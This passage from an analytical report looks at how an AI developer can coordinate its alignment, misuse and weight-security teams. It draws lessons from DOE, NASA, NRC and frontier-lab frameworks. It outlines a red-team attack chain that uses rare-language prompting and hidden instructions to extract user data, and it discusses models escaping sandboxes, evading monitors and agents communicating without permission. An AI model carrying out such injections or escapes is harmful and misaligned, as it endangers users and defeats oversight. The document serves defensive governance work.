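This gives a developer some reason to let its specialist teams differ. An alignment researcher may spend months working out why a model behaves oddly, while a misuse analyst has to respond to the same day's traffic. The two might agree more often if they had the same deadlines and measures of success, but one of them would probably do worse work.

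Lawrence and Lorsch found that people in liaison posts succeeded because of their specialized knowledge, not their status. The successful ones also had an outlook midway between those of the departments they linked. Galbraith likewise wanted integrators who could translate between departments without erasing the differences that made each one good at its job. He thought such people were hard to find and nobody yet knew how to train them.

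Six companies are a small sample, and much of the evidence is executives' reports about their own organizations. The success may also have come first, since a profitable company can more easily afford good specialists and the people who link them.

### The workforce behind Windows Vista

Microsoft's records allowed a much larger test. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) examined whether the structure of a workforce predicts failures in the software it produces. The study covered 3,404 Windows Vista binaries (compiled program files), which together contained more than 50 million lines of code.

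For each file, the researchers combined the record of who had edited the code with Microsoft's data on who reported to whom, and calculated eight measures. These included the number of engineers who had worked on the file and the number of those who had since left the company. Several measures described how scattered the work was. For example, the researchers counted how many organizations within the company had each made more than a tenth of the edits. They also identified the manager whose staff had made more than three-quarters of the edits and recorded that manager's level in the hierarchy.

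An average of 31 engineers worked on each file carried over from earlier versions of Windows, which makes 465 possible pairs by Brooks's formula. On average, only two of them had worked on that file for Windows Server 2003, the release before Vista.

The researchers then tested whether they could use the eight measures to identify the files most prone to failure in the six months after release. They built a statistical model from two-thirds of the files, tried it on the remaining third, and repeated this with 50 random splits. On average, 87 percent of the files the model flagged were failure-prone (its precision), and it flagged 84 percent of all the failure-prone files (its recall). They also compared the model with five others built from conventional measures, using all the files.

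| Basis of the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of changes to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between files | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Information about who had worked on a file therefore predicted its failures better than the number of bugs that engineers had already found in it. However, one of the eight measures is how often engineers edited the file, which reflects little about organization and also appears in the rival model based on code changes. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because engineers from many departments come to fix a troublesome file. The accuracy figures cover all eight measures together, so a manager can't use them to estimate how many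 failures a reorganization would prevent.

Nagappan and colleagues estimated that their measures would work for a team of 30 engineers with three levels of hierarchy. A small alignment team would fall below that.

Later findings are mixed. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes a study of Vista and the open-source programming tool Eclipse, in which a network of both people and code correlated significantly better with failures after release than a network of code alone. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ownership and Contribution Alignment and Code Technical Debt* (2023) reviews research on open-source projects. Having more developers was associated with higher quality, contrary to the assumption behind the Vista measures, but having developers from separate clusters was associated with more security vulnerabilities. The vulnerability finding is more relevant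 to a weight-security team, since attackers exploit vulnerabilities.

### Needed and actual coordination

Two people on distant branches of an organization chart may still talk every day. Cataldo, Herbsleb and Carley (2008) proposed comparing the coordination that work requires with the coordination that takes place, and called the match socio-technical congruence. If ten pairs of engineers edit parts of a program that depend on each other, and seven of those pairs talk about their changes, the match is 70 percent.

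The idea builds on Melvin Conway's 1968 observation that organizations design systems that copy their own lines of communication. A company should therefore arrange its communication to suit the system it wants to build. O'Reilly's *Organizational Complexity Within Microsoft*, a book chapter on the Vista research, reports that doing so speeds up tasks, and treats quality as a separate question.

The evidence that congruence improves quality is weak. *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) studied 25 large open-source projects and found that congruence was unrelated to bugs or to churn, the amount of change to the code. It concluded that if congruence matters, its measurable effect must lie elsewhere. Congruence might affect speed, for example. Open-source developers also do much of their work in public, so a missing conversation may do less damage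 there than in a company whose teams keep secrets from each other.

None of these studies measured rare catastrophes. Lawrence and Lorsch looked at economic results, and the software researchers looked at failures and bugs, which are common enough to count. A developer with badly coordinated teams might still go years without a theft of its weights, so it can't compare arrangements by counting thefts. Coordination that helps with everyday work may also make a catastrophe more likely. Teams that agree quickly will usually release sooner, but sometimes only a stubborn objection prevents a disaster. The research is therefore more useful for deciding where teams need contact than for estimating how much safer the contact will make them.

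### Sorting the AI teams' hand-offs

Thompson's scheme can help a developer decide how much contact each hand-off between its alignment, misuse and weight-security teams needs. The dependence is reciprocal if the second team's result can mean the first team has to change its own work. The classification below applies this test to the hand-offs described earlier, and it is a judgement, not a published finding.

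| Teams | Hand-off | Kind of dependence | Link that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and misuse | Training changes how a model follows instructions, so the filters need new tests | Sequential, or reciprocal if a failed test leads to retraining | Scheduled test after each major change |
| Alignment and misuse | Filters meant for malicious users also restrain a misbehaving model | Reciprocal while anyone runs the model without filters | Joint decision, then daily contact |
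| Misuse and weight security | Evidence of a dangerous capability triggers stronger protection | Sequential | Agreed thresholds and a deadline for results |
| Misuse and weight security | The risk estimate for a release assumes that nobody steals the weights | Sequential | Written assurance before the release |
| Alignment and weight security | The strength of the sandbox depends on how the model tends to behave | Reciprocal | Continuous contact during testing |
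| Alignment and weight security | Researchers need to know whether someone tampered with the training data | Sequential, but reciprocal during an investigation | Routine checks, and a task force when something looks wrong |

All three teams also have pooled dependence, for which common rules are enough. For example, they can rate incidents on the same severity scale without discussing each one.

If the company has fixed its thresholds in advance, the misuse team normally has to send test results to the weight-security team, and receive assurances about theft in return, only once per release. The two teams become reciprocally dependent if the security staff cannot provide the required protection in time. The misuse team then has to estimate the risk again, and its new estimate may change what the security staff should do first.

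The two teams need to work most closely on the sandbox. If a model finds a way onto the internet, security engineers have to tighten the sandbox, which limits the tasks that alignment researchers can set. When the researchers design new tasks, the model may show tendencies nobody has seen before. Thompson would put the people who do this work in one group. His rule applies to individual positions, though, so a developer could bring together the few people who build and use sandboxes and leave the rest of both teams where they are.

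Dependence can also change from week to week. In the invented four-week test, the alignment and misuse teams may have needed little contact while the filters were running. Once the filters were removed, any one team's decision could put the other two teams' work at risk. Yet each of the three followed its own procedures, as though their dependence were pooled. A task force for those four weeks, with one member responsible for checking the evaluator's environment, would have suited the work better.

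A developer then has to check whether the links between its teams work. If teams coordinate through rules, it can check compliance, and if they coordinate through schedules, it can check whether results arrive on time. Mutual adjustment is harder to assess. Thompson expected organizations to judge units that work this way by how much confidence other units express in them. A developer could ask its security engineers whether they trust what the alignment team tells them about a model, and ask the alignment team whether it trusts what the security engineers say about the sandbox. The answers would reveal strained relations, but they might not reveal a mistake that both teams share.

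## What happens when one team does both jobs?

A developer can avoid some of the work of linking its safety and security teams by merging them under one manager. The merged team has one budget and one list of risks, and the manager settles disagreements among the specialists.

Suppose a team responsible for both safety and security can hire one more engineer. Its sandbox has a weakness that a model might exploit, and too many employees can open the files that hold the model's weights. Two separate teams would each ask for the engineer, and an executive who knows little about either problem would have to choose. The manager of a merged team can rank the two problems and assign the engineer the same day. The manager still has to use judgement, because a merger doesn't create a common scale for the two kinds of harm.

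A merged team is quick, and it leaves no problem without an owner, because one manager is responsible for anything that neither the alignment specialists nor the security specialists handle. The US Department of Energy hoped for both benefits when it merged its safety and security offices in 2006.

### One office for safety and security

The Department of Energy owns nuclear laboratories, weapons plants and clean-up sites, which contractors run. It regulates the safety of most of these sites itself. Its programme offices carry out the department's missions, such as research and clean-up, and are mainly responsible for doing so safely. In 2006 the department also had two specialist offices at headquarters, one for environment, safety and health, and one mainly for security that also had some safety duties.

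Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman abolished the Department of Energy's safety and security offices and replaced them with a merged office in a memorandum signed on 30 August 2006, *Establishment of the Office of Health, Safety and Security*. The department's *The Office of Health, Safety and Security* dates the merged office's creation to 1 October. Glenn Podonsky headed the new office and reported directly to the Secretary's office.

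In the plan for the merger, the Department of Energy (2006) gave examples of security measures that could harm its own staff. It was considering remotely operated weapons, and carbon dioxide to deter intruders in vaults. Carbon dioxide can also suffocate employees, so the department wanted safety experts to help evaluate such devices. It also planned harder training for its guards, which would cause more injuries such as twisted ankles. The merged office would weigh security risks against safety risks, and both against the importance of the work.

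The department also expected the two disciplines to learn from each other. It had years of experience enforcing nuclear safety rules but had only recently begun to fine contractors for security violations. Under the plan, one office would enforce both safety and security rules.

Critics feared that security would crowd out safety. *Many Oppose DOE Proposal to Dismantle Office of Environment, Safety and Health*, an article by campaigners, objected that most safety duties would pass to the security office and that safety would lose its own assistant secretary. Senators who had sponsored worker-safety legislation expressed "deep concerns" in their *Letter to U.S. Department of Energy Secretary Samuel W. Bodman* (2006). Members of Congress from both parties had reservations, according to ISHN's *DOE combines safety offices*.

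The department promised that no one area would dominate. About 45 percent of the new organization would work mainly on health and safety, 45 percent on security and 10 percent on support. This planned split doesn't determine which problems get the chief's attention. The department also defended the loss of the assistant secretary, arguing that a career official could stay in the job when the administration changed.

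### What the auditors found in 2008

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the merged office two years after its creation. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) concluded that the office fell short on all five criteria assessed: its independence, its expertise, its ability to review sites and have problems corrected, its enforcement powers and the public's access to its reports.

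The merged office was separate from the programme offices, but it had no part in reviewing the safety basis of new nuclear facilities. A safety basis is the technical analysis meant to show that a facility can operate safely, and the programme offices reviewed and approved it themselves. The merged office also had no staff stationed at the sites, and its head ranked below the heads of the programme offices.

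The merged office didn't always know what it was overseeing, and its database of facilities was out of date. GAO surveyed the department's sites and counted 205 high-hazard nuclear facilities, 31 of which had no approved safety basis that met the rules set in 2001. Over five years, the office and its predecessor had not inspected 8 of the 22 sites with high-hazard nuclear facilities.

GAO attributed these problems largely to the department's decisions to leave duties and staff with the programme offices, not to the merger of safety with security. Some of those decisions predated the merged office. For example, the department had withdrawn its independent safety representatives from the sites in 1999.

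But the department also used the merger to move duties out of the safety office. The old office had more than 20 experts who helped review safety analyses, and none of their positions went to the merged office. The 2006 plan had assigned this work to the programme side on the grounds that it should be a management responsibility. A developer planning a merger could guard against such losses by listing every review its teams do and naming who will do each one afterwards.

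The department called GAO's draft fundamentally flawed and said the auditors had measured the office against their own idea of what it should do. It rejected proposals to give the office a role in safety-basis reviews and a presence at the sites, which it considered expensive and redundant, but generally agreed with the other three recommendations. When the department pointed out that the head of the office had excellent access to the Secretary, GAO replied that a future head might not.

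The dispute was partly about whether independent reviewers should repeat work that managers have already done. GAO thought they should, because a programme office has to complete its mission as well as keep its facility safe. GAO's audit covered only nuclear safety, so it can't show whether the merger improved security or helped the two disciplines work together.

### A different division in 2014

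In February 2014 the Department of Energy announced that it was dissolving the merged office (Nartker, 2014, *DOE UNVEILS NEW APPROACH FOR SAFETY AND SECURITY*). ExchangeMonitor's *DOE deputy secretary suggests changes coming to security oversight* describes earlier speculation that the new Energy Secretary, Ernest Moniz, would separate safety from security. Moniz instead separated the people who wrote the rules from the people who checked compliance with them.

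Both successor offices still combined safety with security. One is a policy office that writes the rules and advises the sites; it started on 5 May 2014, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of the Associate Under Secretary for Environment, Health, Safety and Security*. The other, now called the Office of Enterprise Assessments, inspects and enforces. The Department of Energy (2015) listed worker safety, nuclear safety and security among the second office's duties in a rule that updated the department's regulations to reflect the change.

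Podonsky, who moved from the merged office to the new inspection office, explained the change in a trade publication interview by citing a "natural conflict of interest" in writing policy and then inspecting against it (Jacobson 2014, *DOE's Podonsky, Moury on New Safety/Security Approach*). In 2006, the department had presented the same combination as a strength because it had tried it in its security organization and was pleased with the results.

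The Department of Energy also decided that security needed its own leaders. It appointed chief security officers and set up a committee to develop department-wide security strategy, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DEPT. OF ENERGY FILLS NEW CHIEF SECURITY OFFICER POSITIONS*.

The reorganization slowed some of the work it was supposed to improve. In June 2014, *DOE Safety and Security Reorg. Slowing Down Enforcement Actions, Official Says* (Jacobson and Nartker, 2014) reported that enforcement investigations were continuing at a slower pace while Podonsky set up the new office. The clean-up programme alone had five investigations under way, one of which stemmed from a 2011 complaint. An AI developer that merges its teams shortly before a major release can expect a similar delay.

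The two successor offices have since moved again. Under the Department of Energy's *Briefing on DOE Realignment* (2025), the policy office reports directly to the Secretary's office, while the assessments office moves under the Office of Management. The inspectors, unlike the rule-writers, now have an extra layer of management between them and the Secretary. Nuclear News' *The DOE reorganization's impact on nuclear* (2025) listed the assessments office among those cut from the department's chart, but a Department of Energy (2026) chart dated 15 March shows it still in place, with separate branches for nuclear safety, worker safety, emergency management and cyber assessments. The department still describes the policy office as its central organization for both safety and security.

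The 2014 division suggests that whether an AI developer's alignment and security specialists share a manager matters less than whether that manager also writes the rules and certifies compliance with them.

### Microsoft's AI red team

Microsoft merged the two disciplines more narrowly, within a team that only tests. Its AI red team began in 2018 by looking for conventional security weaknesses and for ways to fool older kinds of AI model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team's work has since broadened. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

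For security, Microsoft's team looks for ways to steal data or passwords or to run unauthorised code. For safety, it checks whether a product generates illegal or harmful content. The split doesn't quite follow users' intent, because Microsoft counts tricking a model into giving criminal advice as a safety problem. The team also plays users who mean no harm. In one operation, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as a person in distress. In another, they asked an image generator for a secretary and a boss without specifying gender, to see whether the images followed stereotypes.

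One of the team's attacks shows why combined skills help. The testers first got an application to reveal some of its internal functions by prompting it in a language that is rare in training data. Next they hid instructions in material the application would read, which made it write a script to run those functions. They then ran the script and extracted private user data. A specialist in model behaviour might have stopped once the application revealed its functions, and a conventional security tester might never have tried prompting it in a rare language.

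The team also tested a video-processing service and found that an outdated component let an attacker use a specially made video file to reach internal systems. This weakness did not involve the AI model, so a team that tested only models would have missed it.

The paper is Microsoft's account of its own work and doesn't compare a merged team with separate ones. It shows how much the merged team relied on others as of January 2025. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI helped it define harmful content, partner teams ran standard safety benchmarks, and outside specialists judged material on subjects such as medicine and chemical weapons. Product teams developed the fixes, so the people who attacked the products in testing were separate from those who built the defences, as Shah and colleagues recommend.

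### Attention, expertise and disagreement

Microsoft's red team worked mainly on application security in 2021 and has increasingly tested for harmful content since. That was a reasonable response to the spread of chatbots, and the team still does security work. But a manager who can quickly move people to a new problem can also neglect an old one, and harms that are easy to measure tend to get more attention. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that security weaknesses are usually reproducible and easy to grade, whereas harmful content may appear only occasionally and people disagree about how bad it is. A developer can set a minimum share of staff for each discipline and have someone outside the team check what those people work on.

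Merging teams doesn't add experts. In 2008 the Energy Department's merged office lacked 2 of the 14 technical experts it wanted for inspections and 2 of the 5 it wanted for enforcement, and borrowed people from elsewhere to fill in. If a developer merges its teams to save money, an alignment researcher may end up reviewing access controls without enough security training, and have less time for alignment. The developer can avoid this by merging the management but keeping the specialist jobs separate, much as the department's assessments office keeps separate branches under one director.

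A merged team can also hide disagreements from executives, which is harder to fix. When two separate teams disagree, each can take its case to an executive, who then knows about the dispute. The manager of a merged team can settle the matter privately and send up one recommendation. The same problem arises when one car engineer holds both the safety and cybersecurity posts, but in a merged team the specialists know they have been overruled and may be reluctant to go over their manager's head.

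A written record and a right of appeal both help. In the Energy Department, inspectors who could not agree with a programme office about how to correct a problem could take the dispute to the Secretary or the deputy. A merged team needs a similar route for disputes among its members, with a rule that the manager cannot block an appeal. Some specialists will still keep quiet, because the manager decides their pay and promotion.

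### When the programme pays its reviewers

A merged team can be separate from the people whose work it reviews. NASA's space shuttle programme had a different problem, because its safety staff depended on the programme they were supposed to check. In January 2003 foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the accident partly to how NASA organized safety.

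Shuttle managers bought safety services from NASA's space centres, and their funding determined how much they could buy, so the reviewers depended on the programme for their livelihoods. At the Johnson Space Center, one official held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, a position the board called a "single point of failure". The official advised the shuttle programme on safety and also ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch, which meant assessing work that was partly the official's own.

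During Columbia's final flight, safety representatives attended the meetings where engineers and managers discussed the foam strike, but they only listened and agreed. Before the Challenger accident in 1986, nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference about whether to launch. In both cases, managers asked worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

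The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority responsible for technical requirements and any waivers of them. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick, gave the reason: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." A shuttle manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would have to persuade someone who was not responsible for the launch schedule.

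Moving the reporting line would not have been enough on its own, because reviewers need both the freedom to object and enough knowledge of the work to see when they should. The board also found that safety staff could not carry out detailed analyses, so the other side almost always had more information in meetings. The Energy Department's merged office was structurally separate from the programme offices, but it too lacked information. It had no staff at the sites, and its list of facilities was outdated.

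The Columbia findings are evidence against placing a safety or security team under whoever must deliver the model, and they raise questions about arrangements such as OpenAI's 2026 merger of safety with research. A separate team that handles both safety and security could lose its independence in the same way if product groups paid for its reviews one release at a time.

The board also warned that any reorganization increases the risk of error at first, because old and new ways of working compete and experienced people move on.

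### The four-week test under one manager

Suppose the developer in the invented case had merged its alignment, misuse and weight-security teams before the outside evaluator arrived. The merged team's manager would decide when to remove the filters, how many accounts to give the evaluator and whether anyone inspects the evaluator's environment. An executive outside the team would still set the release date.

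A week before the test, the manager asks each group of specialists to add its risks to a shared list. The alignment researchers write that the model might do damage if it reaches the internet, but they assume that security staff have closed the connection. The security engineers list only risks involving the weights. Reading the entries together, the manager sees that nobody has checked the connection and sends an engineer to do it that afternoon. The inspection takes a day, so the evaluator still has all four weeks for the test.

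Separate teams could have found the same gap, but only after comparing their lists. The merged team could also have missed it if all its members had regarded the evaluator as a trusted partner, because their list would have reflected that assumption. The flawed list would also have been approved faster, since it needed approval from one manager instead of three.

The manager's background affects what else the team overlooks. Suppose the manager comes from information security and thinks the test is safe once the connection is closed and the passwords are set to expire. An alignment researcher points out that two of the evaluator's tasks may have no permitted solution, which could lead the model to look for one outside the exercise, and asks for three days to check them. The manager refuses because the connection is closed and that seems like enough protection.

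The manager may be right to overrule an objection, but the executive who approves the test sees only the manager's signature. If the team logs the objection and sends it to the executive with the manager's approval, the executive can ask for a second opinion. That opinion should come from someone who does not report to the manager, as the car makers' grade I2 requires of a reviewer. After a full merger, the developer may have nobody outside the team who knows enough to give a second opinion, and would have to hire an outside specialist.

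## How do separate teams work through shared reviews?

Separate teams can give each other the second opinion that a fully merged team may have to hire from outside. To get that opinion in time, a company has to settle in advance what triggers a review, who attends, which documents each side brings, who can block a decision, who resolves a deadlock and what goes on record. US law has required nuclear power plants to make such checks since 2009, and OpenAI has published its procedure for deciding whether to release a model.

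### The rule for American reactors

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, ordered plants to tighten their security. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) turned similar requirements into general rules and added new ones, including section 73.58 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.58).

Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulation *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors*, a plant's operator must assess and manage possible harm to safety, security and the site emergency plan "before implementing changes to plant configurations, facility conditions, or security". For example, the operator must check whether a new pipe weakens security and whether a new fence weakens safety.

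The duty covers both planned and "emergent" work, such as an urgent repair. FindLaw's copy of the rule lists physical modifications, maintenance, new procedures, access restrictions and changes to security assignments as examples. When an operator identifies a potential conflict, it must tell the appropriate staff and take measures that keep the plant both safe and secure. A later version of the rule also covers reactors licensed under part 53, the framework for advanced reactors that the NRC issued in March 2026.

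The rule doesn't prescribe a method. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's voluntary guide, *Managing the Safety/Security Interface* (2015), describes one that the commission accepts.

### Finding the changes that matter

A plant makes too many changes to hold a special meeting about each one. The guide's solution is to include people who understand security in the process that already schedules work. They see proposals from operations, maintenance, fire protection, chemistry and other departments, and safety staff see proposals from security. Operators can use existing committees for this.

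The guide also offers 16 screening questions, such as whether a change could lengthen the response times of armed guards or reduce the time an attacker needs. If any answer is yes, the plant may need to compensate for the change, and whoever did the screening should tell the people affected.

Separate NRC guidance on evaluating plant changes exempts maintenance and certain modifications that will last less than 90 days. Security has no such exemption, and the operator has to deal with any harmful effect before the work begins. An AI developer needs the same rule against exempting temporary changes, because many of its riskiest changes are short. For example, a four-week period without filters would fall well within a 90-day exemption.

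### Barriers, passwords and lines of fire

The guide lists conflicts for reviewers to look for, although it doesn't record how often plants have encountered them. A barrier that slows intruders may also keep emergency crews from fire-suppression equipment. A password on a device that operators use to shut down the reactor could delay them in an emergency.

Safety and maintenance work can weaken security in turn. A parked trailer may block the guards' view, and a tank of hazardous chemicals may sit beside a position guards would use to defend the plant. During a fire, an operator may have to cross the guards' lines of fire on foot to reach equipment.

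Suppose an operator has 10 minutes during a fire to reach a valve and close it by hand, and the job takes 8. The security department plans a locked gate on the route that would add 3 minutes, for a total of 11. The security plan looks better with the gate, but the fire plan still lists 8 minutes because nobody has updated it. If the two departments compare their plans before anyone installs the gate, they can move it or give operators a faster way through. If the gate has to go in at once, the plant can post a guard to open it until the permanent solution is ready. The rule's term for this stopgap is "compensatory action."

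An AI developer's weight-security team may want two people to approve any access to the machines that run a powerful model. That makes theft harder, but it could also delay an engineer who needs to stop the model at night.

### Vetoes, deadlocks and records

By law, whoever decides must keep the plant within both its safety and its security requirements, but neither the rule nor the guide gives security staff a veto. A plant manager can choose the cheaper of two solutions but can't leave the conflict unresolved to save money.

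The guide gives less attention to deadlocks. It recommends that procedures include a way to resolve competing interests, but leaves each operator to choose who makes the final decision. An AI developer shouldn't leave that open, because the law places fewer limits on what its managers may accept. It could name an executive who has authority over all the teams and no launch date to meet, and set a deadline for the decision so that neither side can get its way by waiting.

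The paperwork starts with the documents that propose the change, and the plant's controls should leave a record of who reviewed and approved it. Problems go into the plant's corrective action programme, where staff can track them and look for trends. At least every 24 months, the operator must also audit how well the interface between safety and security works, so the review process is itself examined.

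It is hard to tell how well these shared reviews work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found no known problems with the guide, but it did not measure how many conflicts plants catch or miss. The commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would replace many detailed physical security rules with performance goals. Plants would then have more freedom to choose their security measures, and so more combinations to check against their safety plans.

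### OpenAI's path to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that could cause severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to accelerate AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

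Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally goes through the procedure. So do agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only employees will use them. Existing models also go through it if their conditions of use change significantly, for example because OpenAI wants to publish the weights. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different functions, decides whether the framework applies.

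Staff begin with automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper work such as tests by human experts. For a model that needs safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways severe harm could occur, which measures address each one, how well they work, what risk remains and where the evidence is weak. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest changes.

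OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. They can reject the group's advice, and they can act without its participation because it has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

The ban on filibusters prevents a few reluctant reviewers from stopping a release by never finishing their work. But it also lets leadership skip the review when time is short, which is when a second opinion may be most valuable. OpenAI's leadership may also accept whatever risk remains, while a nuclear operator has to satisfy both sets of requirements.

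The advisory group also depends on the people it advises, because leadership appoints its members and chair and can renew the members' one-year terms. This would probably not satisfy I3, the car makers' strictest grade of independence. The board committee is a stronger check, provided its members are independent. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who would have been overseeing his own decisions. After a 90-day review, the committee put independent governance first among five areas for improvement, and OpenAI adopted its recommendations.

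OpenAI promises to document the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A specialist who was overruled can therefore find out what the group told leadership, which a merged team doesn't guarantee.

### The security questions in that path

The framework's examples of safeguards correspond closely to the work of the three teams. One set addresses malicious users, another addresses a misaligned model, and a third consists of security controls. A model at the High threshold needs security controls whether or not OpenAI releases it, so reviewers have reason to ask who can access the model's weights, whether access requires more than a password, how quickly on-call staff would notice an intruder, and whether outside auditors have tested these controls.

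Reviewers also have to ask whether the security measures would hold against the model itself. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. The safeguards against misalignment therefore include limits on the model's access to the internet and passwords. Alignment researchers need help from security engineers to confirm that those limits work.

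The framework doesn't reserve a seat on the advisory group for the head of security. The first version, from 2023, catalogued in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, named Security among the teams to consult. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a companion document published in May to meet new legal requirements, lets the chief information security officer propose changes to it. That gives security some influence over the rules, but a guaranteed place at each review would matter more.

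A larger gap is in what triggers a review. At a nuclear plant, a change to security triggers a safety check. OpenAI's listed triggers concern new models, new capabilities and new deployment conditions, so an engineer who connects a package server to a research cluster may not trigger any review. OpenAI's framework also provides for another review when there is reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working, but that would happen after the change had been made.

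OpenAI applied the procedure to its upcoming model Astra in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that after a few days of evaluations the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified matching safeguards and security controls. By 18 August, the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some Astra work continued in environments that met stricter requirements, while a significant number of other jobs stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September.

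The trigger therefore worked before release, and it led to security changes as well as more alignment work. But OpenAI was still strengthening its research environments after training a model that might be able to break out of them. The framework also permits a review triggered by a forecast of the model's abilities, which would have left more time for this work.

### Google's safety cases

Google defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protection. Once a model reaches one, the third version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review before external launch. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced this version, and Google updated it in April 2026. In the safety case, a type of document car makers also use, staff must show in detail how they have reduced the risk to a manageable level. Google extended the review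 to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

OpenAI's two reports and Google's safety case contain much the same material, but in a safety case the writers have to argue for a conclusion. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. NASA's managers reversed that burden before the Challenger and Columbia accidents. People writing a safety case can also convince themselves too easily, so someone who didn't help write it needs to read it.

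Both companies link security to the same evidence as their other safeguards, so the teams that work on misuse and the teams that protect model weights at least start from the same finding.

### Signals between reviews

All these procedures begin with a proposal. A strange log entry or an unexplained outage isn't a proposal, so it doesn't start a review, and the person who sees it may not know that it matters to another team. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how one team saw agents communicating without permission in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not see the significance of that finding.

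More frequent reviews would shorten the gap. OpenAI's governance framework provides for lighter evaluations when there is reason to think a model's risks have changed, and for a decision every six months on whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. Under the framework, staff also record the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. This last measure takes little work and may be the most useful, because people outside the review then know what to watch for. For example, if a release depends on a sandbox having no route to the internet, an engineer who finds one knows to call the reviewers back.

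In August 2026 OpenAI described a faster process, in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step as it produces text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a critical security boundary appears to have been broken, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

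The activity is already running at that point, so this isn't strictly a shared review, but it makes the teams decide together while they can still stop the activity. It also helps that work stops by default when the teams are unsure, because after an inconclusive meeting it usually continues. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models, which is a considerable amount. The monitoring will also miss anything the detectors don't recognize, and an odd remark in a researcher's notes won't trigger an alert.

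OpenAI keeps separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. A model that escapes from its sandbox could fall under either. With the joint page, responders don't have to classify the event first.

### When a review becomes routine

If a security specialist at a plant screens 500 changes a year with 16 questions each, the forms will contain 8,000 answers, nearly all of them "no". Reading the last hundred forms as carefully as the first would take unusual discipline. Frequent model releases make careful review difficult in the same way. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because existing ones can be reused. Reuse is efficient, but it also means that most Safeguards Reports will resemble the previous one.

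Attendance doesn't prove much either. Safety representatives attended the Columbia meetings but stayed silent. A better sign is whether reviews ever change anything. If a developer's records show 40 reviews in a row without an objection, a delay or a new condition, somebody should check whether the releases were exceptionally well prepared or the reviews were ineffective.

Nuclear operators have an audit for this every two years. OpenAI's framework allows for deep dives to check whether the quick automated evaluations are reliable, comments on the evidence from outside experts, and changes to the advisory group's members and chair. The 2023 version also included safety drills, but in 2025 OpenAI gave them lower priority than continuous red-teaming of its safeguards. Drills can show whether three teams can reach a decision together outside working hours. Red-teaming doesn't test this, though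 it is good at finding weak filters.

A developer could also occasionally plant a known conflict in the papers for a review, such as a test plan that relies on monitoring that another team has switched off. If nobody notices, the company learns, without any harm done, that its reviewers have stopped comparing documents. The joint alarms need similar care, because staff who receive many false ones will dismiss them more quickly.

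### A review before the four-week test

In the invented case of the outside evaluator, the developer's three teams could stay under separate managers and hold one shared review two weeks before the test. The arrangements might look like this:

| Part of the review | Arrangement for the test |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any plan to run the model without its usual filters, however briefly |
| People | A specialist from each of the three teams, and the employee who deals with the evaluator |
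| Documents | Each team's list of risks, what it assumes others have done, and the evidence |
| Power to block | Any team can hold up the start until an executive rules |
| Deadlock | An executive with no responsibility for the release date decides within two working days |
| Record | The decision, any objections, and the events that would reopen the review |

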